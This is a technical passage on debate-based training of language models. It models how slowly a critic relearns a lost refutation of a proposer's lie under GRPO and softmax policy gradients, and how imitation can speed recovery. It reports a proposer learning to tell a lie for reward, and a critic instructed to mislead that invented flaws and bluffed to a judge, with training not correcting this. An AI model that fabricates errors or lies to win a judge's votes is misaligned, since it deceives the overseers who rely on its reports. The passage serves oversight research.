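Suppose every training step includes one claim that contains the lie, and the program samples eight critiques of that claim. If each critique has probability q of containing the refutation, the probability that at least one of the eight contains it is 1 − (1 − q)⁸. This is 7.7%, or about one step in 13, when q is 1%, and about one step in 1,250 when q is one in 10,000.

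A success has a strong effect when it comes. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If the refutation has a reward of 1 and the other seven critiques have a reward of 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The refutation's normalised advantage is then about +2.6, and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.38.

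One success is still unlikely to restore the refutation. If a single early token decides whether the critique attacks the misused theorem, GRPO's usual clipping limit might let one success raise q only from 1% to about 1.2%. The table gives the average number of steps until q reaches 14%, where the lie no longer raises expected reward, if each success multiplies q by 1.2 or by 2 and q doesn't fall between successes.

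| Starting q | Groups with a refutation | Steps to the first success | Steps to 14%, if each success multiplies q by 1.2 | Steps to 14%, if each success doubles q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 13 | 77 | 25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 1,250 | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0008% | 125,000 | 750,000 | 250,000 |

The mathematics runs by Cui and colleagues lasted 2,400 steps. In a run of that length, a critic that starts with a 1% chance of producing the lost refutation would probably recover it early, and one that starts with a one-in-a-million chance almost certainly wouldn't recover it before the run ended. Prolonged training, which *ProRL* credits with raising pass@k in reasoning models, would mainly help critics whose starting chances fall between those two.

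The waits also depend on how often the proposer tells the lie. If ten claims per step contained it, the first success at a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 125 steps instead of 1,250. This is the best argument for self-correction, because the critic gets more chances to refute the lie as it spreads. But the lie has to become common first, and a run that ends during the wait leaves a proposer that has learned to tell it. The critic also loses its practice again soon after the refutation recovers, because the proposer does better by dropping the lie once q passes 14%.

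Normalisation has a drawback until a refutation is sampled. Suppose none of the eight critiques refutes the lie, but one of them wins a single vote from the judge. Its reward is 0.125 and the others get 0, so its normalised advantage is about 2.6, the same as if it had won all eight votes. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be 0.11 for one vote and 0.875 for eight. At a q of 1%, about 12 groups in 13 contain no refutation, so most updates on the lie reinforce critiques that were just lucky. If those critiques are equally useless, this favours none of them on average, but it shifts the critic's policy at random.

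### Why the probability rises slowly

Recovery would be slow even if training used every critique's exact win rate instead of estimating it from samples. The softmax update to a critique's logit is proportional to that critique's probability, so the logit of a refutation with a probability of 0.01% rises about a hundredth as fast as it would at 1%.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, studied this delay in a single decision with a few possible actions. They ran exact softmax updates on six actions, with random rewards and random starting probabilities. Some runs found the best action quickly. Others stayed near a worse action and took many orders of magnitude longer. They also proved that, for some starting policies, the time to escape a worse action is at least

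t₀ = C / (Δ × π(a*))

Here π(a*) is the starting probability of the best action, Δ is its lead in reward over the second best, and C is a constant. Larger learning rates and rescaled gradients did not work well as remedies, even in these simple problems.

The following table shows the effect of exact updates, at a learning rate of 1, on a critic that can give only two critiques, the refutation and its usual objection. The last column uses the natural policy gradient, which leaves out the factor π.

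| Starting q | Steps to 14%, ordinary softmax updates | Steps to 14%, natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,100 | 11 |
| 1 in a million | 710,000 | 17 |

With ordinary updates, about half of the time is spent on the first doubling of q. The natural gradient avoids this, but the values in the column were calculated as if it were already known how well the refutation would do. In a real run, the critic would still have to produce the refutation first.

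In debate, the best reply also changes when the proposer changes. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of this using matching pennies, where the learner and an opponent each choose heads or tails and the learner wins if the choices match. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails from then on. The learner sees the payoff of every option in every round, so it has nothing to explore. Even so, its regret (its shortfall against the best fixed choice) grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. With a third option that always loses, the regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. A learner without the factor π had almost constant regret in both versions.

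The softmax learner is slow for two reasons. Tails has little probability left when the opponent switches, so its logit rises slowly. Heads now loses, but the learner plays it almost every time, so the average reward is close to the reward for heads. The advantage of heads is therefore close to zero, and its logit barely falls. A critic that almost always objects that a case was skipped would have the same problem when the proposer switched to misusing theorems. The objection would start losing, but training would hardly penalise it because the critic's average reward would be almost as low.

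Random variation in the judge's votes does little to restore a lost refutation. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) show in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* that when a softmax policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, the average update and the noise around it both shrink towards zero. Their alternative changes only the logit of the sampled action, so noisy rewards push that logit up and down until the policy starts trying other actions. It recovered better on simple decision problems and several standard reinforcement learning tasks, but they did not test it on language models.

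Much longer delays are possible in theory. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a chain of situations with at most three actions in each. Even with exact updates and every action equally likely at the start, learning time can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps over which rewards matter. The time needed to learn the right action in one situation is at least roughly the time needed two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, a delay of 1,000 updates becomes about 32,000 two places along the chain, and 5.6 million two places after that.

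This result is a poor guide to a critic that speaks once. The proof assumes that rewards matter over more than about 25 successive decisions, that there are a very large number of situations, and that learning rates are small. If each critique counts as one action, the critic makes only one decision. The escape time found by Mei and colleagues is more relevant to that case, since it requires only one decision and an action that has become rare. A long debate would be closer to the chain, because an opening objection might win only if the critic had also learned how to follow it up.

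### Weights shared across claims

Both proofs assume that every action in every situation has its own parameter, so learning one thing has no effect on anything else. A language model uses the same weights for all its critiques, so one successful attack on a misused theorem can also raise the probability of wordings the critic has never sampled.

Training on other claims may also help restore a lost refutation. Suppose the critic almost never attacks a misused theorem in number theory, but still does so 5% of the time in geometry. About 34% of groups of eight critiques of a suitable geometry problem would then contain the attack. If rewarding it there also made it more likely in number theory, q on the number theory claim could rise before the critic had made a single successful attack on that claim, and recovery could be much faster than in either table. A refutation that has become rare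 on every kind of claim would not recover this way.

Shared weights do not guarantee that a neglected claim will catch up, however. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on how much any one input x can contribute to the expected update:

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 L γ σ(x)^(2/3)

V(x) is the model's expected reward on input x, L is the length of the output, and γ measures how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. The important term is σ(x), the standard deviation of the model's rewards on x. In the two-critique example, σ is 0.07 when q is 1% and 0.007 when q is one in 10,000. A critic therefore learns little from a lie that it almost always loses to or almost always beats. Common optimisers rescale the update, but only for the batch as a whole, so claims on which the critic's rewards vary more still dominate.

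Razin and colleagues showed that this can happen in language models. In three of seven text-generation datasets, many inputs had low average rewards with almost no spread. On two of these datasets, rewards tended to change less during reinforcement learning for inputs that had less spread before training, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.46. The correlations were only 0.05 and 0.16 when the models learned by imitating correct outputs. Training on the other inputs had not been enough to bring rewards on the low-spread inputs up to the same level.

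To test whether poor exploration was the cause, the researchers also trained small classifiers with few enough possible answers to compute the exact expected update. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach high reward in a reasonable time on inputs where the right answer was rare at the start. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified linear model, the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/σ². In the two-critique example, 1/σ² is again roughly proportional to 1/q.

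The language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, are tiny by current standards, and they often failed because they continued the text instead of doing the task. A modern critic may generalize from one claim to another much more readily. The experiments therefore show that training on some inputs can fail to improve a model's performance on neglected ones, even though the same weights handle both, but they don't show how often this would happen in debate.

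### Debaters told to mislead

The most direct evidence of recovery in debate training comes from runs in which Kenton and colleagues told debaters to mislead. Training overrode the proposer's instruction to give wrong answers. They estimate that this took about 20% of the training steps in the runs without a critic.

The proposer's recovery is encouraging, but the skill it recovered earns reward on almost every problem. Correct solutions must also have remained common enough for training to find and reinforce them. A lost refutation may earn reward on only a few claims and appear in very few critiques.

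In another run with the weakened judge, the researchers told the critic to mislead as well, by attacking correct solutions and defending incorrect ones. At first the critic was vague and pedantic, and it often missed blatant errors or conceded to plainly wrong mathematics. Later it invented arithmetic errors and other flaws, and bluffed frequently. The judge believed the critic, and training did not correct this behaviour.

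The proposer's peak accuracy was still roughly the same as in ordinary debates with this judge, although the judge's verdicts were worse. Anyone who looked only at the proposer's accuracy would have concluded that both debaters had recovered.

The critic's reward favored only part of what it was instructed to do. Defending a wrong solution loses votes, so training should discourage it, but attacking a correct solution with an invented error wins votes if the judge believes it, so the reward does not discourage that. Critics with normal prompts also bluffed in front of this judge, so the instruction may not be why the fabrications continued. The result is therefore weak evidence that training fails to undo a bad habit, and better evidence that it restores only what the judge rewards. If an invented flaw wins as many votes as a real one, relearning the real refutation does not increase the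 critic's reward.

Kenton and colleagues call these prompts a relatively mild stress test and leave misleading behaviour learned in training to future work. Ignoring an instruction may be easier than relearning an argument, because an instruction leaves the model's weights unchanged, while the training that narrows a critic changes them.

### A judge that is hard to persuade

A refutation can be slow to return even when it is sound and the critic has found it. In Kenton and colleagues' side experiment with an answer key, the critic learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to bring the judge to the right verdict. The two rewards measured different tasks, so the learning curves are not directly comparable. Persuading the judge was also harder than in ordinary debate, because the critic had to get the judge to accept correct solutions as well as reject wrong ones.

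The researchers did not test whether the judge changed its verdict too rarely or was too noisy, but either fault would also slow the recovery of a lost refutation.

Refuting a lie has a smaller reward advantage when the judge is harder to persuade. Suppose the lie still wins 60% of its debates after a refutation, instead of 10%. The critic's reward is then 0.4 for refuting it and 0.2 for any other reply. Under the exact two-critique updates, progress is less than a third as fast. q also has to rise further, because lying is now the better strategy until q reaches 50%. If q starts at one in 10,000, recovery takes about 25,000 steps instead of 7,100.

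*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model gives a policy's outputs nearly equal rewards, both the reward and the true quality of the outputs improve slowly, even if the reward model is accurate. How much the rewards vary depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a judge that works well for training a varied critic may work badly for a narrowed one. The judge can give the lost refutation a high score and still give almost identical scores to the critiques that the narrowed critic actually writes.

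Noise matters most when the lead is small. Suppose a stubborn judge gives a refutation 25% of its votes on average and every other critique 20%. With eight votes per debate, at least one of seven useless critiques will outscore the refutation in about 69% of groups. If the refutation instead averages 90%, this happens in only about one group in a thousand. More votes per debate would reduce the noise but not increase the refutation's lead.

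Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that a critic recovered slowly after it had stopped challenging claims on one topic, and more slowly when the judge was weaker.

### Showing the critic the missing argument

A developer who doesn't want to wait could train the critic to imitate examples of the refutation before resuming reinforcement learning. Imitation doesn't require the critic to sample the argument first. In the linear model of Razin and colleagues, the time imitation needs grows at most with the logarithm of 1/σ, so the refutation's rarity slows imitation much less than it slows reinforcement learning.

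They also tested this on one of the question-answering datasets where rewards had little spread. Reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, while imitation followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.54. When the imitation phase used only 1% of the inputs and 40% of the usual steps, later reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward obtained after the full phase. Raising the sampling temperature or adding an entropy bonus did not improve the training reward. These methods spread probability over a vast number of texts, very few of which are good answers.

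For a critic, imitation would only need to make the refutation common enough to sample. Raising its probability, q, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 would cut the average wait for a first success from 1,250 steps to 13. The examples to imitate could come from a copy of the model saved before debate training. If that copy made the refutation 1% of the time, 300 critiques would have about a 95% chance of including it at least once.

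Someone would still have to suspect that the trained critic had stopped making the sound refutation, and then pick it out from the other 299 critiques. Both steps are easier with planted flaws, because the developer knows what the critic should have said. On claims the developer cannot check, the judge may be the only way to tell which critique is right, and it may already have accepted the false claim.
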